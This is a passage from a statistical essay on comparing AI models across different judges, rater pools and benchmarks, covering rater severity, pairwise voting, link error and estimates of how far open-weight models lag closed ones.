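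The new Gemma judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so a single correction for strictness would move many scores in the wrong direction. For either judge, even a line fitted to all 220 proposals in the main comparison set explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual scores shifted. Some of that variation is random and no conversion could remove it, but for Gemma a large part was consistent when the researchers split the data in half.

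Recalibration can still be useful when only a cutoff matters. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as the judge, scores on the larger set fell by 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the cutoff. A curve fitted to the anchors reduced this to 19%. It could not improve the ranking, because a curve that always rises keeps proposals in the same order. Scores on the anchors had also fallen by only 0.45 standard deviations, which understated the shift on the larger set.

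The researchers propose a check of about 200 judge calls before replacing a judge. If the new judge gives most anchors the same score or can't separate good ones from bad, the operator should not use it. If the order of the anchors changes more than it does between repeat runs, the operator should regrade everything or keep the old judge. If only the average moves, recalibration may be enough. The researchers set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, and two later tests on commercial judges checked the diagnosis more than the remedies. Gemma's shift was also almost three times as large on the anchors as on ordinary proposals, which is another reason for caution.

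If benchmark operators have kept the models' answers, a simpler option is to have the new judge grade all of them, which puts old and new models under the same judge without running any model again. Keeping the old judge would also keep scores comparable, but its grading may be poor. The new Qwen and Gemma judges separated sound anchors from flawed ones much more clearly than their predecessors did, and the gap for Gemma grew from 1.0 to 3.9 standard deviations.

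## Human ratings from separate groups of people

A new automated judge can regrade every stored answer, but having people do this is slow and expensive. As a result, two sets of models are often rated by different groups of people who never saw the same answers. Whether those ratings are comparable depends partly on whether the raters scored each answer or chose the better of two.

### Strict raters or weak models

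Suppose group 1 gives its models an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, and group 2 gives a different set of models an average of 3.8. If the groups are equally strict, group 1's models are better. If group 2 would rate any answer 0.4 points lower than group 1 would, the two sets of models are equally good. If the difference in strictness is 0.6 points, group 2's models are better.

Linacre (1989), in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*, extended the one-parameter item response formula, also called the Rasch model, to cover raters. His many-facet version gives each rater a severity S. For ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, it sets

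ln(Pk / Pk−1) = θ − S − Fk,

where θ is the quality of the answer, Pk is the probability of a rating of k, and Fk is the difficulty of getting a k instead of the rating just below it. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5 and F5 is 1. A rater with a severity of 0 is then 1.65 times as likely to give it a 5 as a 4. For a rater who is one logit stricter, the ratio is 0.61. Analysts can add more terms. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which applies the formula to ratings of summaries, includes one for the aspect of the summary that the raters scored, because high scores are harder to get on some aspects than on others.

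If two raters score some of the same answers, the fit can use those answers to estimate how much stricter one rater is and correct their other ratings. If the groups don't overlap, the severity term doesn't help, because adding the same constant to the quality of every model and the severity of every rater in group 2 leaves θ − S, and so every prediction, unchanged. The same problem occurs with models and scaffolds in an unconnected graph.

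*Subset connectedness*, a page in the Winsteps manual for Linacre's software, explains that when the data form separate subsets, the program reports one of infinitely many equally good solutions. The program lists the subsets as a warning, but the standard errors and measures of fit look normal. Someone who saw only the published scores and their margins of error could not detect the problem.

An analyst can still get an answer by assuming that the two groups are equally strict, which attributes the whole 0.4-point gap to the models, or that the two sets of models are equally good, which attributes it all to the raters. The manual suggests trying more than one assumption to see which gives more sensible results. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, warns that such assumptions are always partly arbitrary and will favor some of the people or models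 at the expense of others. He recommends analyzing ratings as they come in, while there is still time to arrange some overlap.

Overlap can be inexpensive. In *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs*, Linacre describes a plan in which 32 students write three essays each and 12 judges mark eight essays each. Only one judge marks each essay, but each student's three essays go to different judges, which links all the students and judges. The plan needs 96 ratings, 8% of what it would take for every judge to mark every essay, although the resulting estimates are imprecise. A company testing AI models could similarly send some of each model's answers to each group of raters, without paying for any answer to be scored twice.

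The formula also assumes that a rater is equally strict with every model. A rater who dislikes long answers is stricter with the models that write them, and a single severity for each rater can't capture that.

### What choosing between two answers cancels

When a rater chooses between two answers, severity cancels:

(θi − S) − (θj − S) = θi − θj.

Strict and lenient groups with the same tastes should therefore vote the same way, which is a major advantage of pairwise voting. But it doesn't correct for carelessness or differences in taste.

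Suppose 30% of a group's votes are random clicks. If the true gap between two models is 200 Elo points, the stronger model has a 76% chance of winning each of the other votes. Its overall win rate is 0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 50%, or 68%, which corresponds to a measured gap of about 132 points.

| True gap (Elo points) | Apparent gap with 30% random votes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 69 |
| 200 | 132 |
| 400 | 226 |
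| 800 | 292 |

Stretching the careless group's scale can't fully undo this, because large gaps shrink by a greater proportion than small ones. If 30% of votes are random, no model can win more than 85% of its contests against another, so the gap measured from direct votes can't exceed 301 points. The apparent gap also depends on which models raters compare. Two models that are truly 400 points apart appear 226 points apart if raters compare them directly, but 265 points apart if raters compare each only with a third model halfway between them.

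Raters who click at random pull every win rate toward 50% without changing which model is ahead, but differences in taste can change the order. If one group likes short answers and another likes detailed ones, they may rank the same two models in opposite orders, and rescaling the win rates can't make the two rankings agree.

### Rankings by region, age and politics

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models in late 2023. Participants opened each conversation with their own prompt, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded these ratings as scores from 1 to 100, but they warn that such scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. For their main ranking, they compared each person's ratings only with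 that person's other ratings, which removes differences in how harshly people rate, as a vote does.

Some models' ranks depended heavily on where the raters came from. Compared with their overall ranks, Llama 7B was seven places lower among participants in Asia, Mistral 7B was seven places higher among those in Africa, and PaLM 2 was four places lower among those in the United States. Some of these differences may be noise, because the top ten models had fairly similar shares of the support when the researchers drew random samples of 100 participants.

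The models' results also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did well when participants raised controversial topics but not when they could ask about anything, and Claude 2 did the opposite. When the researchers applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT models did significantly better than in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr did worse. The two datasets had different raters and topics, and the researchers had also told the models in PRISM to answer in 50 words or fewer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the raters.

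A larger and more recent study is HUMAINE, by the recruitment company Prolific. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, paid 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models, for at least three turns, and then chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers recruited 22 groups, each defined by country and either age, ethnicity or politics, and each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

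On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Since the groups were of similar size, chance should have had a similar effect on all three figures. Chance probably can't explain why the figure for age was about twice as large as the others, but it could account for much of the figure for ethnicity. The differences between groups may also be smaller than these shifts in rank suggest, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, and a small change in score could move a model several places.

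Raters' age could make a large difference to which models rank near the top. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of the same age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. That probability describes the average preference of the two countries' adults, so young Americans could still prefer Magistral.

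HUMAINE also shows that the question raters are asked can change the unit. Participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked for the overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Many rating programs count a tie as half a win for each model, which affects the fit as a random vote would. If ties were equally common at every gap, a 65% tie rate would shrink a 200-point gap to 64 points. Petrova and colleagues avoid this by giving ties a separate term in their formula.

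*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyzes a later, larger version of the dataset, with 174,000 votes on 33 models, and looks for pairs of models on which different groups have opposite preferences. To keep the comparisons within each group well connected, the analysis includes only 15 of the models. Even then, the smallest ethnic group has 1,392 votes, about 13 for each pair of models. If a group truly prefers one model by 60 to 40, a sample of 13 votes will favor the other one 23% of the time. Some of the apparent disagreements between small groups are therefore probably due to chance.

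### Different voters on the same site

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, divided about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models by language and ranked the models separately for each language family. The top five models' ranks in these families differed from their overall ranks by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4, one of the five, came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

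These figures probably exaggerate the effect of language. The researchers fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, but connecting 52 models takes at least 51 different pairings. In their example from Italian creative writing, a Llama 4 model beat a GPT-4.1 model and o3 beat a Nova model. The fit ranked all four models even though no votes compared a model from one pair with a model from the other.

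The researchers also judged each group's ranking by how well it predicted the votes used to fit it. A ranking fitted to a few dozen votes can match them closely by chance, and it can place models that never lose extremely far ahead of the others. The much larger score gaps within language groups may therefore reflect sparse data as well as agreement among voters. Testing the rankings on votes left out of the fit would help distinguish these two explanations.

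The paper also finds that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because another voter chose the opposite winner for the same pair of models. The same percentage would cancel out if all groups had the same tastes and the average pair split its votes 64 to 36, so this is little evidence that groups disagree. Language may still matter a great deal, since a model can be much better in one language than in another.

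Arena's Expert category, which contains only the hardest prompts from expert users, shows more reliably how much scores can change. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares 139 models' scores in this category with their general scores, using data from December 1, 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Grok 4.1 by 5 points on general prompts (1460 to 1465) but led by 105 on expert prompts (1545 to 1440). Its predicted win rate against Grok is 49% from the general scores and 65% from the expert scores.

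Opus 4.5 gained 85 points, more than any other model, and the largest loss mentioned is 70 points, for one of Google's open Gemma models. If the shifts roughly follow a bell curve, a range of 155 points among 139 models suggests a standard deviation of about 30. Some of that is sampling error. It also reflects a change in questions as well as raters, because the people who write the expert prompts vote on the answers. The part due to the raters alone could therefore be smaller.

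Scale AI, a data-labeling company, runs a rival leaderboard called SEAL Showdown, which has contributors in more than 100 countries. They vote without pay in return for free access to the models, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). While a user is chatting with one model, the site occasionally offers a blind comparison between that model's next answer and another model's. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the users' median age is 31 and 89% have a college degree.

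*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Showdown users in different professions prefer different models. It fitted 108,176 votes with and without separate model preferences for each profession. The improvement in fit gave a test statistic of 393, whereas chance alone would give about 209, so preferences almost certainly differ by profession. Controlling for prompt topic reduced the statistic to 305, still far more than chance would explain.

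With so many votes, however, even small differences are easy to detect. When two models are closely matched, shifting the gap between them by δ logits adds about δ²/4 per vote to the statistic. An excess of 184 spread across 108,176 votes therefore corresponds to a typical shift of about 14 Elo points in the gap, or 10 points after controlling for topic. The shift can be much larger for particular professions and models.

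Gu and colleagues found that software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models much higher on coding tasks than other users did. Both groups' scores are measured relative to Llama 4 Maverick, so if engineers had a lower opinion of Llama than other users did, every other model would score higher on the engineers' scale. The ratings would show a special preference for Claude only if the Claude models also gained on models other than Llama.

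### Different boards, different statistics

Showdown's rankings can differ sharply from those of other leaderboards. GPT-5 had a narrow lead on LMArena around its launch in August 2025, according to Wildeford's *GPT-5*. In November, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* ranked it 14th, 19th or 21st among 22 entries, with a worse rank the more it reasoned before answering.

Scale AI suspected that voting in the middle of a conversation might explain GPT-5's poor results on Showdown. It asked annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with 12 other models, and GPT-5 still lost most of its comparisons with 11 of them. The voting procedure is therefore a less likely explanation, but the voters, prompts and model settings may all have differed between Showdown and LMArena. GPT-5 Chat, a version without the extra reasoning, tied for first place on Showdown, so the ranking depends heavily on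 which version is tested.

Raters can also appear to disagree because their votes were analyzed differently. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 12th on Showdown in November, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE. Showdown corrects its rankings for answer length, formatting and loading time. Without these corrections, the preview version tied for first on the same Showdown votes. Anyone comparing two groups of raters should therefore analyze both sets of votes the same way before concluding that the groups disagree.

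### The error that more votes cannot remove

Suppose four models have ratings from both groups, and a fifth has a rating only from group 1. An analyst can estimate the average shift between the groups from the four shared models and use it to predict the fifth model's rating in group 2. But each model also has its own shift, the model-by-pool interaction. If these individual shifts have a standard deviation of τ and there are n shared models, the standard error of the prediction is at least

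√(τ² + τ²/n).

The τ² term comes from the fifth model's own shift, which nobody has observed, and the τ²/n term comes from the error in the average shift. With a τ of 30 Elo points and four shared models, the standard error is about 34 points, and the 95% interval is ±66. The formula does not include the number of votes, so more votes from each group on the models it has already rated would not reduce this error.

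| Shared models | Standard error (Elo points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | ±83 |
| 4 | 34 | ±66 |
| 10 | 31 | ±62 |
| Unlimited | 30 | ±59 |

These intervals assume that the analyst already knows τ. Estimating it from only four models would widen the interval from ±66 to ±107.

A prediction with an error of 34 points can still be useful. Suppose group 2's own votes determine another model's rating precisely. If the fifth model's predicted rating is 50 points higher, there is about a 93% chance that group 2 would prefer the fifth model. If it is only 10 points higher, the chance is 62%.

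The value of τ depends on the groups. Arena's expert and general categories suggest about 30 points, while typical differences between professions on Showdown seem smaller. It also helps if the shared models resemble the new one. On Arena, Anthropic's models gained 22 points on average with expert prompts, while Google's models without extended reasoning lost 29. Using only Anthropic models as the bridge would overestimate the expert score of a typical one of these Google models by about 51 points.

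Asking group 2 to rate the fifth model avoids the problem. About 107 votes against evenly matched, well-established opponents would give a standard error of 34 points, the same as the prediction from four shared models. With 400 votes, the 95% interval would shrink to about ±34 points. If the second group is still available, collecting a few hundred votes from it is better than converting ratings from the first group.

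### Four ways to connect the groups

The best way to connect two groups depends on whether they score answers or vote between them. The table compares four options.

| Bridge | Links separate scores? | Links separate votes? | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared models | Yes | Yes | Models have the same relative quality in both groups |
| Identical answers or pairs of answers | Yes | Yes, if the pairs connect the models | The shared prompts represent what each group would ask |
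| Shared raters | Yes | Not by themselves | Raters are equally strict in both groups |
| Random assignment of raters | Yes | Not by itself | Chance alone decides which group a rater joins |

**Shared models**, meaning those rated by both groups, are often the only way to link the groups' ratings for someone working from published leaderboards. Each group usually writes its own prompts, so a shift in a model's rating between groups reflects both the raters' tastes and what they asked.

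Having both groups judge the same pairs of answers removes the difference in prompts. If the groups still disagree more than two random halves of one group do, their tastes or levels of care must differ. Showing some pairs to the same person twice helps to distinguish differences in taste from differences in care. A rater who clicks at random 30% of the time, and otherwise always makes the same choice on a given pair, would repeat about 75% of their votes. Inconsistent votes are not always careless, though, because raters may also change their minds about close pairs.

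Raters can also judge stored answers after the models are no longer available, which is impossible in a live contest. If the operator has answers to the same prompts from a model in each pool, both groups can compare the two models directly. The result will apply to those prompts, which may not represent what people in either group would ask on their own.

**Shared raters** are useful when people give scores. Suppose ten people rate models in both pools, and each person's strictness varies between the pools with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The average difference then has a standard error of about 0.1 points, so an adjusted gap of 0.4 points between the two sets of models would be unlikely to come from changes in strictness. (This ignores the error in the individual ratings.)

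Having the same people vote in two separate pools does not make the pools comparable, because a rater's severity applies to both systems in a pair and cancels out. Someone who prefers A to B in one pool and C to D in the other has given no information about how A compares with C. They would need to vote on a pair with one system from each pool.

**Random assignment** works even if the groups share no raters or models, as long as the raters give scores. An operator recruits one pool of raters and randomly assigns each one a set of models to score. The groups should then be equally strict on average, which justifies the assumption that Linacre calls partly arbitrary in other cases. Assigning people at random is routine, although forming random groups of AI models is impractical.

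Chance can still put stricter raters in one group. If raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average severities of two groups of 100 will differ by no more than about 0.14 points in 95% of assignments. The gap between 4.2 and 3.8 would then be good evidence that the first set of models is better, if the prompts are comparable. With ten raters in each group, the averages could differ by up to 0.44 points in 95% of assignments, so strictness alone could explain the gap.

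When raters vote on pairs of models, assigning them to groups at random makes the groups similar in average taste and carelessness. The operator still needs models that appear in both pools, or votes that compare models across the pools, because the gap between two models can't be estimated if no votes connect them. With random groups, a shared model's shift from one group to the other comes only from chance, so τ falls as the groups grow. More votes alone can't remove the error these shifts cause, but it would shrink toward zero if the operator also kept recruiting raters.

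Two leaderboards with separate volunteers don't meet this condition, even if each site assigns its own visitors to models at random. The volunteers chose which site to use, and that choice may be related to their age, work or interest in AI.

### Matching voters to a population

If two groups of raters give different results because of their age or politics, an analyst can try to remove the difference by reweighting both groups to match the same population. Suppose model A leads model B by 60 points among people under 35 and by 20 among those aged 35 to 54, but trails by 40 among those 55 and over. If these age groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the raters, A's average lead is 38 points. Reweighting to a population split 30%, 30% and 40% reduces the lead to 8 points.

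HUMAINE uses a version of this method. Petrova and colleagues estimate how much each age, ethnic and political group's opinion of a model differs from the average, then calculate

θpop = θ + α Σ wg ug,

where θ is the model's average strength, ug is the adjustment for group g and wg is that group's share of the population in census data. The sum covers all three characteristics, and α, which is 1/√3, keeps their combined effect on the same scale as that of one characteristic.

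Reweighting makes the scores less precise. In the example, each vote from someone 55 or over counts four times and each vote from someone under 35 counts as half a vote, so 1,000 votes provide about as much information as 490 votes from a sample that already matched the population. On Showdown, 7.4% of users are 55 or over, so matching a population in which 37% are that old would mean counting each of their votes five times. Reweighting can't correct for a group that has no voters.

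The method also assumes that the people who vote have the same tastes as others in their demographic group. A 60-year-old who takes online surveys or tests chatbots for fun may be much more comfortable with AI than most people of that age. Giving that person's vote more weight would not correct the difference and could make the result less representative.

Petrova and colleagues did not include gender, education or income. Their formula also adds together the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it would miss a preference specific to, say, young Republicans. Reweighting Arena's votes is even harder for outsiders, because the public data that Moondra and colleagues used do not include voters' identities or the number of votes each person cast.

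Even with correct weights, the two groups may use different prompts, and one may click at random more often. An analyst can check how much reweighting helped by comparing the shared models' shifts before and after. If the standard deviation of the shifts falls from 30 points to 10, demographics probably explained most of the disagreement, and with four shared models, the 95% interval for a new model shrinks from ±66 points to about ±22. If the standard deviation stays near 30, the groups differ in some way that the weights do not capture.

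## When a comparison across pools is not justified

The claim that model A in pool 1 is better than model C in pool 2 rests on five premises:

1. A chain of results connects A to C.
2. Both pools measure the same construct.
3. The link between the pools holds for A and C, not just for the average model.
4. A and C lie within the range of the items or models that determined the link.
5. The gap between A and C is larger than the combined error.

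If any premise is false, the scores do not support the claim, although the claim may still be true. More data can fix only some of these failures.

### How each premise fails

If no chain of results connects models in different pools, the data are consistent with any gap between them, even if a fitting program that uses a prior produces an estimate. Adding results within each pool does not help estimate this gap, but even a few results between the pools give some information about it.

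Two tests can have the same label but measure different things. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, placed its open-weight model GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, based on standard benchmarks. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, where models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Running the tests more times would make both findings more precise but would not reconcile them. The remedy is to limit the claim to particular coding tasks or to write a test of the ability that matters to the person asking.

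A link can also be right on average and wrong for one of the models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 in The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A link built from Claude models to predict progress through the network from short-task scores would therefore overrate GLM-5.2. Running GLM-5.2 on the network would correct this error, but adding more Claude models to the link would not.

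The range premise fails when a test is too easy or too hard for the models being compared. AISI has since built a harder network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Scores that count only completed attacks therefore set a lower limit on Astra's ability and an upper limit on Sol's. They show that Astra is stronger on this network but not by how much. Adding tasks of intermediate difficulty would help measure the gap much more than repeating the runs would.

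If only the error premise fails, more data can help, provided that it reduces the largest source of error.

### A 40-point lead that is not established

Suppose a link converts A's rating to 1240 on the scale of pool 2, where C is rated 1200. Each rating has a standard error of 8 Elo points within its own pool, and the link has a standard error of 30. If the errors are independent, the standard error of A's lead is

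√(8² + 8² + 30²) ≈ 32.

The 95% interval is 40 ± 63 points, or −23 to 103. A's predicted win rate against C could be between 47% and 64%, so the data don't establish that A leads C.

The margins of error within the pools don't include the error of the link between them. Each margin is about 16 points, which puts A between 1224 and 1256 and C between 1184 and 1216. Because these ranges don't overlap, someone who looked only at them would probably conclude that the comparison is justified.

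| Change to the example | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | ±63 |
| Unlimited votes within both pools | 30 | ±59 |
| Link error halved to 15 | 19 | ±37 |
| Link error ignored | 11 | ±22 |

To establish a 40-point lead, the analyst would have to reduce the link error to about 17 points. If the error comes from having few shared models, that would take about three times as many shared models. If it comes mainly from A's model-by-pool interaction, more shared models would barely reduce it, so someone would have to test A in pool 2.

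### Kimi K3's score from a single benchmark

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after Moonshot AI released the model, places K3 on a scale of overall cyber ability. K3's score came from one benchmark, ExploitBench, because the model's hosting setup limited which tests AISI and CAISI could run. The other models' scores came from more tasks and covered more areas of cybersecurity.

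ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a known vulnerability in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models earn partial credit for 16 milestones on the way to a full exploit. K3 earned 32% of the available credit, and GLM-5.2 earned 24%.

The assessment gives K3 a wider margin of error than the other models and explains that K3's score came from a single benchmark. The extra width probably covers only sampling error. CAISI's formula gives each model one ability, which in effect treats 41 tasks about one piece of software as a sample of all cyber tasks. The intervals widen when there are fewer results, but they don't account for a model being better at writing exploits than at other kinds of hacking.

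The missing allowance could be large. CAISI published scores for four models on both ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are 3 points apart on ExploitBench but 22 points apart on the hacking challenges. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but trails it on the hacking challenges.

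The four models' differences between the two tests have a standard deviation of about 0.42 logits, or 72 Elo points. Using these models to predict K3's score on the hacking challenges from its 32% on ExploitBench gives a best guess of 49%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 81%. That range includes the scores of all four models in the table. Most of the width comes from the differences between the tests and from having only four models to estimate them, so more ExploitBench runs would hardly narrow the interval.

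Even as a measure of exploit writing, 41 tasks leave more uncertainty than the published standard errors suggest. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If that error accounted for the choice of vulnerabilities, the model's scores on individual vulnerabilities would have a standard deviation of only about 6 points, or roughly one milestone out of 16. The error therefore probably measures how much the score would change if CAISI reran the same 41 tasks, not if it chose different vulnerabilities. The K3 assessment gives GLM-5.2 24% instead of 21.4%, so some detail of the runs or the scoring may have changed.

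The assessment's main conclusions are better supported because they compare models on the same tests and need no link. K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. It also got further through The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. On ExploitBench, those US models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 achieved it on none. These results support ranking K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the leading US models in cyber ability.

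Step counts do not show how large the gaps between models are. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the 32 steps are not equal units of work, since later ones take longer and need more specialist knowledge. So K3's six-step lead over GLM-5.2 can't be compared directly with its 11.5-step deficit to the US models.

More data can fix the main weakness in K3's overall score. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by July 27, which would let anyone run the missing tests. AISI said it would test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public.

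### Which estimates of the open-weight lag conflict

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones raise the same problems. An analyst usually finds a closed model with about the same score as the open one and counts the months between them. Recent estimates include those of AISI and CAISI, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

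| Estimate | Open model | Tests | Months counted to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's results, as interpreted by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Release, April 2026 | About 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | Release, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Each model's release | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
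| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | December 3, 2026 | About 3 months |

Some of the spread comes from counting to different dates. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. The model's score was the same on both dates, so the gap grew only because 29 days had passed.

Barry's estimate also measures the lag to a date after the model's release. The October edition of *The Epoch Brief* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Those models were six to seven months old in mid-October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If it kept to that schedule, the lag at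 release was about four and a half to five and a half months. This is within AISI's range of four to seven months, so the two estimates don't conflict, though they describe different models.

**Different domains** explain other gaps. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 imply a lag of about six months in overall capability and four in cybersecurity. AISI's results on short hacking tasks also imply a four-month lag, and both institutes matched the model to Opus 4.6. Because they used different tasks, their agreement is fairly good evidence of a four-month lag in that kind of hacking.

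AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by almost seven months on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on this test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag here could be longer than the seven months in AISI's headline. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because they come from fewer tests.

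The two estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro conflict if both are meant to describe its general capability. They cover the same model and measure the lag to the same release, but one puts it at about two months and the other at about eight. The shorter figure doesn't depend only on tests the developer chose. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis' index, puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind, compared with about six months for GLM-5.2 by CAISI's overall measure.

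The dispute does not seem to be about whether DeepSeek reported its scores accurately, since CAISI reproduced the company's result on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's report did not include the three tests on which V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by a wide margin: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not choose these three because of the results.

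One explanation is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Private tests may also cover different skills. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, so secrecy alone can't explain V4 Pro's poor results. To separate the two explanations, someone could write new private questions to a public benchmark's specification and compare the model's scores on both.

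Until then, the eight-month estimate probably better predicts how V4 Pro will do on unfamiliar work, because CAISI fixed its tests in advance and kept some of them private. The two-month estimate may be more relevant for tasks that closely resemble the public benchmarks. Neither estimate applies to open-weight models in general.

The estimates also can't be combined into a trend. The eight-month figure from May and the three-month figure from December are based on different models, tests and counting rules, so the drop doesn't show that open models are catching up quickly. Comparisons that use one method over time are more informative. AISI found that the cyber lag shrank from 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025 to 4–7 months for the two it tested in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May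 2026 on its general measure. Both could be right, since open models may be catching up in cybersecurity but not elsewhere.

Small errors in scores can also cause large errors in lags. Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index because the tests in the company's main index change between versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which a closed model had first reached 177 days earlier. A score 4% lower would therefore have almost doubled Kimi's lag. Closed models improve in jumps, so a small error in an open model's score may change its lag by several months or not at all.

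### When a decision cannot wait

There is a good case for comparing models even when some premises are doubtful. AISI argues that the lag in open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare before today's most advanced hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. Developers can't withdraw open weights once people have downloaded them. A security team that waited for a precise estimate of the lag could lose the time it needed to prepare. If the plausible range is four to seven months, and preparing too late is much more harmful than preparing too early, the team should plan for four months or less.

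An unproven lead can also help a buyer choose a model. In the 40-point example, if the errors follow a bell curve and the buyer knows nothing else about the models, A has about an 89% chance of being better than C. A buyer choosing between them at the same price should choose A. But a buyer who already uses C, and for whom switching is worthwhile only if A leads by at least 50 points, may do better to stay with C, because the chance of a lead that large is about 38%.

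This defense works when the only problem is a large error that the analyst has estimated properly. If the pools are unconnected or measure different things, the 89% has no basis. The buyer may still have to choose, but should rely on price, a trial or knowledge of the models instead of a converted score.

### What to report instead of a single ranking

The safest option is to publish a separate ranking for each pool. Readers can sometimes combine the rankings without converting any scores. If A clearly beats B in pool 1 and B clearly beats C in pool 2, then A probably beats C, as long as the three models would rank in the same order in both pools. This assumption is weaker than the one needed for a full link, which also depends on the distances between models. But this method works only if a shared model ranks between the two being compared. If B beats both A and C, the rankings don't show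 which of those two is better.

Another option is to give a range and state the assumptions behind it. In the opening example, with scores of 70% and 60% on different benchmarks, A is better than C unless the second benchmark is more than 0.44 logits harder than the first. Someone who knows both sets of questions may be able to judge whether that is plausible. Similarly, the 40-point lead disappears if the conversion favors A by 40 points or more.

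An analyst can also drop each shared model in turn and see how much the answer changes. In the earlier example with six shared models, P led Q by 52 Elo points. Dropping one at a time gives leads between 31 and 66 points. P stays ahead in all six cases, but that does not establish the lead, because the 95% interval for the shift was ±73 points. The six calculations use mostly the same data, so their results tend to be similar. This method is better for finding a result that depends on one unusual model than for measuring the total error.

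The same is true of the link between METR's two versions in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. For the model with an eight-hour horizon on the old version, the converted horizon ranges from about 10 to 14 hours when one shared system is left out at a time. The full 95% interval is wider, from 8 to 18 hours.

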